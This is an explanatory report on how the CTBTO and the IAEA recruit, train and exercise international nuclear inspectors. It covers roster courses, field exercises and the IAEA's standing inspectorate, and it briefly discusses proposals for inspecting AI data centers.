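# Training and Field Exercises for International Inspectors, from Nuclear Treaties to AI Data Centers

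## Why inspectors are trained for inspections that may never happen

Treaty organizations send international inspectors into a country to check whether its government is keeping a promise to other governments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna travel constantly to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, prepares to investigate suspected nuclear explosions, but it has never carried out a real inspection because its treaty is not in force. Its inspectors train for years for a visit that nobody has yet requested and nobody may ever request. How the two organizations keep their inspectors competent has recently become relevant outside nuclear arms control, because some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need inspectors for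 data centers.

### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not taken effect. Nearly every state in the world has signed it. A July 2026 factsheet lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026). The latest ratification came from Tonga on 7 July (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states on a fixed list, chosen because they had nuclear technology, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

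In the meantime, the CTBTO is formally a preparatory commission, with nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. Most of what it can do now is remote monitoring. Its International Monitoring System has 337 planned stations and laboratories, over 90 percent of which are running. They detect tremors in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected every test that North Korea has declared. Remote sensors may still leave doubt about what happened at a particular spot, especially if an underground explosion releases no radioactivity. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, said in an announcement by CTBTO (2025) that final confirmation must still come from what people find on the ground.

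### From request to final report

In an on-site inspection, international inspectors visit a place in a state to gather facts about whether that state broke the treaty. The rules are in Article IV of the treaty and in its Protocol, both reprinted in CTBTO (2023). Any state party may request an inspection of any other. It must support the request with data from the monitoring network, its own technical information (such as satellite data), or both. It must also give the estimated place and time of the suspicious event and mark the proposed inspection area on a map. After the request, nearly every step has a deadline.

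| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General, who would head the organization, has passed the request to the state in question, which then gets up to 72 hours to explain the event |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council has voted on the inspection |
| 6 days after the request | The team has arrived at an agreed point of entry |
| 25 days after approval | The team has sent the Council a progress report |
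| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it |
| 130 days after approval | The inspection ends in any case |

Inspectors have to move quickly because some evidence of a secret test soon disappears. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a group of experts listed the traces that such a test might leave. Craters, underground cavities and changes in the water table last for a long time, but aftershocks die down, and Chinese delegates pointed out that xenon-133, a gas that can reveal a test, would be gone after two weeks. A government with something to hide can also clear away debris or disguise a new road. If the Council takes its full four days to decide, the team has two days left to assemble, pack and reach the border. It must then start work within 72 hours of arriving, as Arms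 Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* notes.

The desire for speed conflicted with a fear of spying. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be a rare last resort, and Israel in particular did not want hostile neighbors to use them to get into its sensitive facilities. Delegates debated whether to use a "red light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it, or a "green light" procedure, which requires the Council's approval first. The finished treaty uses both. In the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), an unofficial copy of the text, Article II gives the Executive Council 51 member states from six world regions. At least 30 of them must vote in favor before an inspection can begin, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. That threshold is a compromise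 between a bare majority (26) and the two thirds (34) that the Council needs for most other matters of substance. After the Council receives the progress report, the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it.

The first phase, up to the progress report, is for narrowing the search. CTBTO's *On-site inspections*, a brochure from 2009, lists the usual methods: looking for oddities on the surface, measuring radiation, taking samples and listening for aftershocks. More intrusive work, such as mapping the magnetic field or sending radar pulses into the ground, comes in the second phase. The team may also ask to drill and to extend the inspection by up to 70 days beyond the normal 60, and each request needs its own majority vote. The brochure describes the 130-day maximum as applying if drilling is required, but the treaty text is broader. To request an extension, the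 team only has to consider the extra time essential to its task and name the techniques it will use.

The inspection area is also limited to 1,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Berlin, and may not stretch more than 50 kilometers in any direction. The team may have no more than 40 members in the country at once, except during drilling, and none may be a citizen of the inspected state or of the state that requested the inspection. With 40 people in the largest permitted area, each would have 25 square kilometers to cover, and in practice more, because some of them have to run the camp, the laboratory and the talks with the hosts. The inspected state must let the team move about and work, but it may negotiate limits, known as managed access, to protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing.

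### Inspectors report, states judge

The inspection team reports what it did, what it found, and how much cooperation and access the hosts gave, but it does not decide whether the inspected state broke the treaty. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft, and its comments go into an annex. The report then goes to all states parties, and the Executive Council considers whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the Council thinks more must be done, the conference of all the parties can suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, and the matter can go to the United Nations.

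This division of labor was deliberate. During the talks about the data center in Vienna that analyzes the sensor readings, some developing countries wanted the center to declare violations openly. According to UNIDIR, the majority held that assessing compliance takes political judgment and therefore belongs to states, and there was no lasting dispute over this. Inspectors' findings therefore have to withstand scrutiny from 51 governments, some of them friendly to the inspected state, and even a correct observation is worth very little if the team failed to document it properly.

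The IAEA, by contrast, inspects routinely and needs no accusation to do so. Its safeguards are the measures it uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons, and they rest on agreements that, according to the IAEA, were in force with 191 states in mid-2025. Under these agreements, inspectors visit places that governments have declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, or about eight a day, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency also draws its own conclusions about the states it inspects and says when it cannot. It has announced that it can no longer draw one for a group of states whose older agreements restrict its checks.

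### Standing inspectorate or roster

A standing inspectorate is a staff of full-time inspectors employed by a treaty body. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each have one. The IAEA makes thousands of checks each year and could hardly manage without it. The test ban treaty instead provides for a roster, a list of trained people with other jobs whom the organization can call up for an inspection. According to Arms Control Today, the negotiators chose a roster because they expected inspections to be rare.

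The chemical weapons treaty, which many of the same diplomats had just finished, helps explain why they expected this. It has routine inspections, which check what states have declared, and "challenge" inspections, for when one state suspects another. The test ban negotiators kept only the challenge inspection. UNIDIR reports that delegates dismissed routine inspections as unnecessary because a nuclear test is a single event. Unless one has happened, inspectors have nothing to visit, whereas a chemical plant operates every day and can be visited every year. Employing full-time inspectors would have meant paying them to wait for decades.

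Events since then have not proved them wrong. By the organization's count, states have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996. If each had led to an inspection, a team would have gone out about once every three years. False alarms could lead to more inspections, though a state that requests one without good grounds may have to pay for the preparations and may lose its right to make requests for a time.

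Once the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force, each state party will have 30 days to propose inspectors, and the CTBTO may add members of its own staff. Any state may refuse particular inspectors, who then cannot work on its territory, but it may not remove anyone from a team after being notified of an inspection. For now, the CTBTO trains "surrogate inspectors", whom states nominate to act as inspectors until the treaty is in force. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training* puts the number on the roster at about 170, including staff members. They stay on it as long as their governments continue to nominate them, they refresh their skills and they remain physically fit.

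About 170 people are listed for 40 places, but not all of them could serve. Citizens of the two states in dispute are excluded, as is anyone the inspected state has refused, and others may be unable to leave their jobs at a few days' notice for what may be two months in the field. Those who remain must also cover the right mix of specialties. The organization has never had to assemble a team for a real inspection, and it has published no estimate of how many people would turn up.

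### Practice without the real thing

The people who run the sensors get real practice every day from earthquakes, and they have also been able to test the network against North Korea's explosions. Inspectors have no comparable practice because nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. The only way to rehearse one is to invent a suspicious event, find a country willing to lend its territory, and send a team to investigate. The CTBTO has held large exercises of this kind in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and in Namibia in October and November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the latest involved about 250 experts.

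Training could not wait until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had its missing ratifications. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 required states ratifies, and its verification system has to be ready on that date. Six months is not long to form an inspection team from geologists, radiation specialists and negotiators who have never worked together.

The possibility of an inspection may also deter cheating even if nobody ever requests one. During the negotiations, supporters of short-notice inspections compared them to random drug tests for athletes, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive within days has less reason to cheat. If so, a long run without inspections might be a sign of success. But deterrence works only if governments believe that a team could come and would find something, and that belief depends on training and on exercises that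 others can watch. The argument is hard to verify because nobody can count the nuclear tests that were prevented. It also cannot fully apply yet, because no government currently faces the prospect of an inspection.

### AI in December 2026

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter AI data centers, and no inspectorate exists to send them, though both have been proposed. Industry leaders disagree about how much control they want. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, and an agreement that President Trump had top executives sign in September relies mainly on self-regulation. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop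 a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named two UN bodies as a starting point, neither of which has inspectors: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence.

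## How the test ban organization trains inspectors who have other jobs

Governments first nominate the surrogate inspectors who come from outside the CTBTO's staff. These inspectors then train for years, in courses of a few days or weeks that they fit around their regular jobs.

### From nomination to the roster

In March 2016, the organization invited states to nominate candidates for 50 training places and gave them about seven weeks to reply. According to CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*, candidates had to be experts already in a relevant technique, such as measuring radiation in the field, listening for aftershocks or mapping the magnetic field. They also needed "perfect command of English" and had to be willing to work in harsh and remote places. Because they already know the science, the organization only has to teach them the treaty's rules, its own equipment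 and procedures, and how to work as a team.

Until recently, CTBTO trained inspectors in cycles, each with a new cohort. The first two cycles produced more than 100 surrogate inspectors. The third began in 2016 and was supposed to last about three and a half years, but CTBTO says it ended in 2021. In October 2018, 70 trainees from 44 states came to a test range in Arniston, South Africa, for almost three weeks of courses. CTBTO reports that they rehearsed the launch of an inspection, the arrival and the search, mostly outdoors, and had lessons in negotiation, leadership and working across cultures. The last week included a course on spotting suspicious features from the ground and from helicopters.

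Newer recruits go through what the organization calls its linear training programme, which it plans to keep using once the treaty is in force. The programme includes refresher training, and newcomers can join partway through by taking a regional introductory course, held every two years. The examples below come from the CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

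| Course | Date and length | Participants | What they practiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | October–November 2023, 6 days | 36 trainees from 17 countries | Treaty rules, navigation, radio, sampling, negotiation |
| Health, safety and security | November 2023, 6 days | 77 trainees from 37 states | First aid, protective clothing, decontamination, convoys, mine awareness |
| Field operations support | April 2025, 5 days | 28 from 18 states | Supporting an inspection, from planning the deployment to the work after it ends |
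| Reporting for team leaders | June 2025, 4 days | 13 from 10 states | Writing the reports that the treaty requires, negotiating with the inspected state |
| Seismology software (online) | July–August 2025, 7 weeks | 15 | Analyzing recordings of aftershocks |
| Data flow and management | November 2025, 5 days | 23 from 13 states | Planning missions, assigning people and equipment, updating the search, writing up results |

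The introductory block ends with a course on visual observation and radiation techniques. Trainees then specialize according to the job they would have on a team. The people chosen to lead the inspection team in Namibia, and their deputies, also spent two days in London in July 2025 working on how they make decisions, and then had two online mentoring sessions.

The 2023 introductory course ended with a day in the field. Instructors gave the trainees a scenario, and the trainees planned a mission, prepared their equipment and divided the jobs. They then found their way from a practice base to marked points on an Austrian army site, where they had to negotiate with an instructor playing the inspected state. The safety course a week later ended with a similar exercise that added radiation measurements, decontamination and a record of who had handled each sample. Back at the base, the trainees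 handed over their tablets and memory sticks, wrote a report and briefed the others. In one drill, a powder that glows under black light stood in for radioactive contamination, so the trainees could check themselves afterwards.

For 2025, CTBTO counts 140 roster members from the three cycles and another 96 people in the linear program, from 74 states in all. The 140 is well below the roughly 170 listed on the organization's undated training page. The larger count includes staff members, so the two may not cover the same people, but some of the difference could be people who have dropped out.

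### Four sizes of exercise

The organization also holds exercises, because courses reveal little about whether dozens of people from different countries could run an inspection together. In a tabletop exercise, players make decisions on paper in a meeting room. A directed exercise covers a single component of an inspection, a build-up exercise covers some of the phases, and an integrated field exercise covers nearly all of them together. The organization usually holds the cheaper kinds before the more expensive ones. In 2009, for example, it held a directed exercise and a tabletop exercise on the more intrusive techniques that inspectors may use after their progress report.

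In an earlier tabletop exercise, in October 1998, American and Russian specialists spent six days in Snezhinsk, Russia, practicing inspections of two imaginary countries. Each side wrote a scenario for the other and played the inspected state in it. The exercise covered only the first 25 days of an inspection and mostly left out logistics.

In the Russian scenario, the government blamed a magnitude 4.0 tremor on a chemical blast at an open-cast mine. The American inspectors began with the mines and a radioactive waste store, where they detected cesium. Their seismometers recorded 84 events in two days, but only one registered at more than one station, because the Russians had filled the data with local noise from sources such as heavy machinery. The Americans ignored events that only one station had recorded. The remaining events clustered in one part of the inspection area and led them to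 the explosion.

The Russian inspectors set out 30 seismic stations in a grid, four kilometers apart. They detected aftershocks at once but could not locate them well because the stations were too far apart. They kept monitoring for up to 21 days, by which time they had also detected argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion creates in the surrounding rock.

Both teams found the site. The Russians flew over the whole area because they assumed that their maps were incomplete, while the Americans trusted the maps and flew to places that looked interesting. The exercise also revealed a disagreement about the treaty before it could disrupt a real inspection. The Americans wanted to divide their 12 hours of flying time into many short trips, and a Russian evaluator objected that no country would put up with that for weeks. But a nuclear test had taken place in both scenarios,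 so the exercise could not show whether either team would have cleared an innocent country. Photographs also could not replace the view from a helicopter, and the organizers expected that a real team would find it very hard to combine what 10 to 20 people had observed each day.

### The build-up exercises of 2012 and 2013

After its first integrated field exercise, in Kazakhstan in 2008, the CTBTO decided to rehearse the phases of an inspection separately before combining them again. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) summarizes how 83 participants judged the first two of these build-up exercises when they met in Vienna in the autumn of 2012.

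The April 2012 exercise covered the launch of an inspection, the days between a state's request and the team's departure. Staff from across the organization ran a support center, drafted an inspection plan, rehearsed the selection of inspectors and packed equipment. In September, more than 90 people practiced the beginning and end of an inspection over seven working days. They moved 65 tonnes of equipment and put up 17 tents, with help from the Austrian military. The inspectors presented their mandate, let the inspected state check their equipment and built a base. Later they drafted their findings and took down the base.

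Many of the problems were mundane. In April, the equipment database was not fully working, and the staff struggled to produce an equipment list, a problem they had fixed by September. Several groups in the support center shared responsibility for logistics, so each might have assumed that another was handling an urgent task. In September, the inspection team had no health and safety officer, and the organizers allowed only five or six hours for the closing phase.

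Participants in the workshop concluded that rehearsing phase by phase worked and that the organization had made considerable progress in logistics and planning since 2008. They wanted more attention paid to health and safety and to checking equipment at the base. Many of them had planned the exercises or taken part in them, so their approval of the phased approach is weaker evidence than the long list of faults they drew up.

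They also discussed the third exercise, which the organization planned for May and June 2013 at a military site in Hungary. It would give a team 12 days of actual searching. The planners wanted the inspectors to choose techniques to answer questions about the site, not just to show that the equipment worked. They expected some trainees to see certain instruments for the first time. Inspectors would be able to collect gas from the soil, but the organization did not expect to have the equipment to analyze it. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, describes a wider series of exercises and tests held from 2009 on in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan, including trials of infrared sensors and of radios that an inspected state could not listen in on.

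The organization followed a similar pattern in its 2022–2025 exercise program, whose last large rehearsal was a build-up exercise in Hungary in 2024. According to CTBTO, staff track the lessons from that exercise until they have dealt with each one. The purchases that followed were again mostly for logistics: two generators for the base and five containers for sending equipment by cargo aircraft. Staff also used the lessons to revise the method for evaluating the next integrated exercise.

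### The store and training center at Seibersdorf

The CTBTO stores equipment and holds many of its courses at its Technology Support and Training Centre in Seibersdorf, Austria, so trainees can practice on the equipment they would take on an inspection. The center has training rooms that staff can combine or divide, a practice base of operations and a simulator for learning how to behave on a helicopter flight. The safety course of November 2023 was the first event to use all the center's training rooms and facilities at once, and staff recorded the presentations as refresher material for people already on the roster.

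Equipment has to be ready before anyone requests an inspection, because the team must reach the border within six days of the request. The inspected state may check what the team brings, so the organization first has to certify that the equipment meets the treaty's requirements. Sweeney reports that the organization does the slow work of maintaining, calibrating, testing and cleaning in advance, which leaves only paperwork and a signature for the day of a request. A database records each item's location and last calibration date. Since 2025, it has also held the shipping details for dangerous goods and linked to software that plans how to load the containers.

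The integrated exercises do not test whether all this would be fast enough. According to Xinhua, about 150 tonnes of equipment went to Namibia by sea and air. Some of it was presumably there to support the exercise, but a real inspection team would not have time to send equipment by sea.

### How a roster loses skill

People on a roster change jobs, retire or lose their government's nomination, and the organization may not notice until it needs them. At the 2012 workshop, specialists in visual observation warned that many of their colleagues from the second training cycle might not be available for the 2014 exercise in Jordan, so the organization might have to train more people. Staff who had tried to assemble a team on paper found gaps in the roster database. They asked for more frequent updates, especially before training and practice call-ups, and for information that would help with visas.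 They also wanted a system for renewing inspectors' contracts before anyone requests an inspection.

Inspectors who stay on the roster have few chances to practice. The organization held integrated field exercises in 2008 and 2014, but the next did not come until October 2026. The entire third training cycle, from 2016 to 2021, fell into that gap, so its members had no earlier chance to use their training in an integrated exercise. The pandemic also interrupted ordinary training. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Division Holds First In-Person Course Since COVID-19 Pandemic Began* describes how surrogate inspectors met again in November 2022 to practice setting up, running and dismantling a base.

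Inspectors get little practice, and some techniques have been practiced even less. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, reviews 17 kinds of inspection activity that the treaty permits. The 2008 exercise fully covered four and left out eight, including measuring radioactive xenon. The 2014 exercise covered most of the rest, but neither exercise included drilling or resonance seismometry, a way of looking for underground cavities. One stated aim for 2026 was to make sure that the organization still had the abilities it had built up. Participants in the 2012 workshop had already noted that capabilities "can atrophy if not regularly tested".

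The gap before the latest exercise grew partly because its first host, Sri Lanka, told the organization in February 2025 that it could not hold it. CTBTO gives no reason. Namibia had offered to host an integrated exercise in 2022, so the staff reviewed that offer and concluded that the area, infrastructure and support it described were still suitable. In May 2025, the member states authorized negotiations with Namibia. A small delegation went there in June, and in November Namibia announced that it would be the host. The organization postponed the exercise to 2026 and adjusted its program of work. Because there is only one exercise per decade, a host's withdrawal can make every inspector wait another year for it.

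No exercise so far has fully tested whether people on the roster would come when called, and integrated exercises mainly test people who have known for months that they would take part. In 2008, the organizers selected the team and arranged its travel in advance, without keeping to the treaty's deadlines. The April 2012 exercise simulated most of the call-up to avoid the cost of flying people to Vienna. Experts at the workshop accepted that the 2014 exercise could not test the call-up in real time either, since the organizers would need to choose inspectors, obtain visas and ship equipment long beforehand. They suggested a smaller, separate exercise for these steps, or at least working through them on paper.

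### What happens between exercises

To slow the loss of skill, the organization now requires roster members to show each year that they are ready. From October to December 2025, it listed every member as "pending refresher" until they passed two timed online tests, one on the introductory courses and one on the advanced course. Those who passed returned to full roster status for the next cycle. The tests show which members have forgotten the procedures, and probably which ones no longer answer messages, but they don't measure field skills such as setting up a seismic station in the heat.

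The organization ran eight sessions at Seibersdorf in 2025, in which 45 experts from 21 states practiced with the equipment in small groups. Later that year, 13 experts from seven states joined Slovak specialists at the Čachtická cave in western Slovakia to test several ways of looking underground. They also used distributed acoustic sensing, which turns a fiber-optic cable into a long row of vibration sensors, for the first time in an active seismic survey for on-site inspection. These events and the year's courses at Seibersdorf and in Vienna reached at most about 120 different people, roughly half of the 236 on the roster or in training.

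Some roster members also help to teach. At the data management course in November 2025, a few worked alongside the instructors, which refreshed their own knowledge and put them in contact with the next cohort. The organization's permanent staff also provide continuity. In the April 2012 exercise, a core group of staff started planning immediately, as they would in a real inspection while the other inspectors traveled to Vienna. Summers and Bramnik expected staff to make up about a third of the participants in Namibia.

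Written procedures also help, provided they do not change too often. The organization revised many of its documents in 2025 to include lessons from courses and exercises, but it left the draft operational manual for the Namibian exercise unchanged so that people could train with the version they would use in the field.

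## How the IAEA trains and renews a permanent inspectorate

The IAEA employs its inspectors full time, so it can train new ones for half a year and then send them on real inspections with experienced colleagues. The CTBTO can do neither. But a standing inspectorate also has weaknesses. IAEA inspectors spend much of their time checking states' declarations, which may be poor practice for noticing what states have left out. The agency also limits how long most of them can stay.

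### An inspector's first year

New IAEA inspectors arrive with professional experience. In its vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), the agency asked for a degree in a subject such as physics, engineering or international relations, a specialization relevant to nuclear technology, and at least five years of experience. It offered a three-year contract and said recruits would have to be available for all of a training program from March to August 2026.

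The program starts with the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which has become much longer. IAEA Bulletin (2001) lists it as a ten-week course. By 2010 it took about three months, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a six-month course with ten modules. Eleven new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025. The course is meant to bring people from different fields to a common level. In 2001, about a quarter of the inspectors had a background in nuclear physics or related sciences and a fifth in nuclear engineering, but a few came from accounting, economics or business.

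Much of what they learn is a kind of bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps records of its material, and the state sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count and identify the items, and take their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011), a set of slides from one of the course's modules, includes the thresholds inspectors work with. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material could go straight into a weapon, within three months if the same material has been inside a reactor, and within a year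 if a state would first have to enrich or irradiate it.

Inspectors may have to work near radioactive material, so the basic curriculum includes radiation protection. A doctor must clear each recruit for this work, and the agency continues to monitor their health and exposure.

Another early subject is non-destructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without opening or altering it. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays and neutrons, so inspectors can use detectors to identify what is in a container and estimate how much there is. Since 1980, every new inspector has had to take a two-week course in these techniques within their first year, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the US weapons laboratory that teaches it. In the laboratory's *Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, trainees work in small groups and measure real nuclear material. In one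 exercise, the instructor hands the class a small container, and they use a detector to find out whether it holds plutonium. The laboratory has trained more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors over the past half century.

New inspectors combine their skills in the Comprehensive Inspection Exercise, held at a working reactor. They get an overview of the plant and its accounts, audit the records, check the fresh and spent fuel, and practice using seals and cameras. One of their instruments is a modified night-vision device that picks up the faint glow of spent fuel under water. They document everything as they would in a normal inspection. The agency held three of these exercises in the year to June 2025.

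*Training the IAEA Inspectors* (IAEA Bulletin, 2010) describes a class of 13 that had just finished the introductory course. The trainees had taken written and oral tests, in which they had to identify correct statements about the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The course ended with an exercise at an operating nuclear power plant. One trainee was a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator. Another had spent 20 years at Indonesia's nuclear energy agency, most recently as a senior safety engineer, but still found much that was new, including the legal side of safeguards and how inspectors carry out their checks.

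After the exercise, new inspectors go into the field with more experienced ones. Under the 2001 curriculum, they had to return within a year or two for courses on further measurement techniques and more complicated facilities. Some of these facilities handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors cannot simply count items. By then the new inspectors would have had plenty of practice, since an inspector travels for IAEA work around 100 days a year. Few people on the CTBTO's roster have probably spent 100 days on inspection exercises in their whole careers.

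### What inspectors did not see in Iraq

The bookkeeping only works for material that a state has declared. In 1991, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program showed how much this left out. Zahradnik's slides include two maps of Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. The first marks the two reactors and the fuel fabrication laboratory that Iraq had declared and opened to inspectors, on a site with more than 80 numbered locations. The second shows what Iraq had hidden there, including research on enriching uranium with lasers, chemicals and electromagnets, the production of uranium metal, the reprocessing of fuel, and theoretical work on weapons.

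Better training alone would not have solved this. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, describes the common belief at the time that the agency could check only whether declared material was accounted for. Routine inspections took place at agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, so inspectors had no routine access to neighboring buildings. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In states that accept it, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model text in 1997, gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site with 2 to 24 hours' notice.

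Inspectors also had to learn how to use this access. From the early 1990s, the agency developed what it called an enhanced curriculum, mainly for people with experience in the field.

| Course | What it added to material accounting |
|---|---|
| Seminar on strengthened safeguards (1 week) | Why the system changed and what states now have to provide |
| Environmental sampling | Wiping surfaces to collect traces of undeclared work |
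| Design information at research reactors | Recognizing the misuse of a declared facility |
| Proliferation indicators | Recognizing signs of secret nuclear work and, to a limited degree, of weapons work |
| Enhanced observational skills | Looking, remembering and drawing conclusions from what one has seen |
| Complementary access | Preparing, carrying out and reporting on visits under the Additional Protocol |
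| State evaluation workshop (4 days) | Combining declarations with other information about a whole country |

The agency later added a course on satellite images and another on the nuclear fuel cycle for the staff who follow a particular country. It also taught people to use software for gathering information and made an information security course mandatory for the whole safeguards department.

### Training people to notice

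The IAEA Bulletin distinguishes between what to look for and how to look. The courses on research reactors and proliferation indicators taught the first, and the course on observation taught the second. An auditor knows in advance what an error would look like, such as a pool that holds 39 fuel assemblies when the books list 40. Undeclared work does not appear in the books, so inspectors have to know what a building would contain if the declaration were true, and then notice what does not fit. For example, a power supply far too large for a small laboratory would mean little to an inspector who did not know how much electricity some enrichment methods need.

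Inspectors may also have to rely on memory. According to Zahradnik, visual observation can complement a camera or replace one. Inspectors follow a process from one piece of equipment to the next, check that it is consistent with the declaration, and ask about anything unclear. This "challenges your professional competence", according to the slides. By 2011, then, the introductory course itself covered observation and the lesson of Tuwaitha. Therese Renis, an experienced inspector who taught part of the 2010 course, said that inspectors always look for signs of undeclared activities while measuring material and auditing the books.

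An inspector may notice an odd detail without knowing what it means. The state evaluation workshop therefore taught staff to combine information from many sources, and inspectors today work in groups that evaluate a whole country. These groups can compare an inspector's observations with the state's declarations, satellite images, laboratory results and trade data. An unexplained pump might seem important only after an analyst finds out who sold it. Detecting undeclared activities thus depends on inspectors recording details before they know whether they matter.

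There is little evidence on how well these courses work. The 2001 article describes what they teach but does not report whether inspectors who took them noticed more than others. One of its three authors was the head of the agency's training section. Nobody can count the undeclared activities that inspectors have missed. A course on indicators must also draw largely on known methods, so it may be less useful against a state that finds a new one. Zahradnik warns in the final slide that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

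The agency designs its courses using the Systematic Approach to Training, which it took from the nuclear power industry, where operators use it to qualify plant staff. A training officer analyzes what trainees must be able to do, then designs the course, prepares the materials, teaches the course, and evaluates whether it worked. A 2026 IAEA notice for a training officer's post still lists these five steps. The method suits tasks with a known right answer, such as measuring the enrichment of a fuel rod. An instructor can test observation in the same way only by knowing what there was to notice.

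Inspectors who look for concealment must also know the limits of their rights. VCDNP described a few cases in which inspectors did not know or follow a facility's safety rules, did not fully understand the legal limits on the agency, or became combative with their hosts. It recommended more training in what inspectors may ask for and how to ask. The 2001 curriculum already included a course on communication skills, so either the course was not enough or some inspectors who needed it did not take it.

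### Borrowed reactors

The agency has no nuclear power plant of its own to train in, so it relies on member states' facilities. In the year to June 2025, it offered its safeguards staff 47 different courses and held them 78 times, including 34 times outside Vienna, mostly at those facilities. There, inspectors practice every stage of a visit, from preparation to reporting, as well as checking a facility's design and making the short-notice visits that the Additional Protocol allows. The courses in Vienna focus more on analyzing information and evaluating states.

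States provide the facilities, and often the instructors, through their support programs for the IAEA. In mid-2025, these programs had over 60 active tasks related to training. The agency calls access to the facilities critical for inspectors to practice and develop their skills. It has also asked states to help with a new module on basic industrial safety, which would teach inspectors to recognize hazards and would pass on the knowledge of experienced colleagues.

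This arrangement is cheap and realistic, but it depends on states. A government could stop lending a plant, and the agency could hardly build a replacement. Inspectors also learn what a normal facility looks like in countries that are willing to show theirs, so a plant in another country may look unusual to them for innocent reasons. They probably correct for this as they see more plants.

The agency also trains the national and regional authorities that keep track of nuclear material in the states it inspects. In the same year, it held more than 20 events for them, with over 350 experts from 147 states. A separate program for Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana included a mock inspection. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency called ABACC, also train their own inspectors. An October 2025 course listed by ABACC (2025) combined theory with laboratory exercises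 on seals and surveillance.

### Candidates from countries with little nuclear industry

An inspectorate that hires only people with nuclear experience will draw most of them from countries with nuclear industries. In 2001, the IAEA's inspectors came from 69 countries, but most were from industrialized ones. In the operations divisions, which carry out the inspections, 38 percent came from developing countries. The agency explained that states with an advanced nuclear industry had more experienced professionals.

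The IAEA has run a traineeship since 1983 to widen the supply of potential inspectors. Its *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places for about eight months from 1 February 2027, mainly in Vienna. Governments nominate the candidates, who need a degree in science or engineering and good English. The selection committee prefers candidates from countries with few nationals on the agency's staff, or with limited, expanding or no nuclear activities. Trainees study nuclear physics, radiation protection, reactors and the fuel cycle, and get an introduction to safeguards. They receive about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that.

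The traineeship does not guarantee a job at the IAEA. Candidates and their governments must acknowledge this in writing, and former trainees who apply for a post compete with everyone else. Many could not apply to be inspectors straight away, because two years of experience is only desirable for the traineeship, while the 2025 inspector vacancy required five. They may instead work for their own country's nuclear authority, which is also one of the program's aims.

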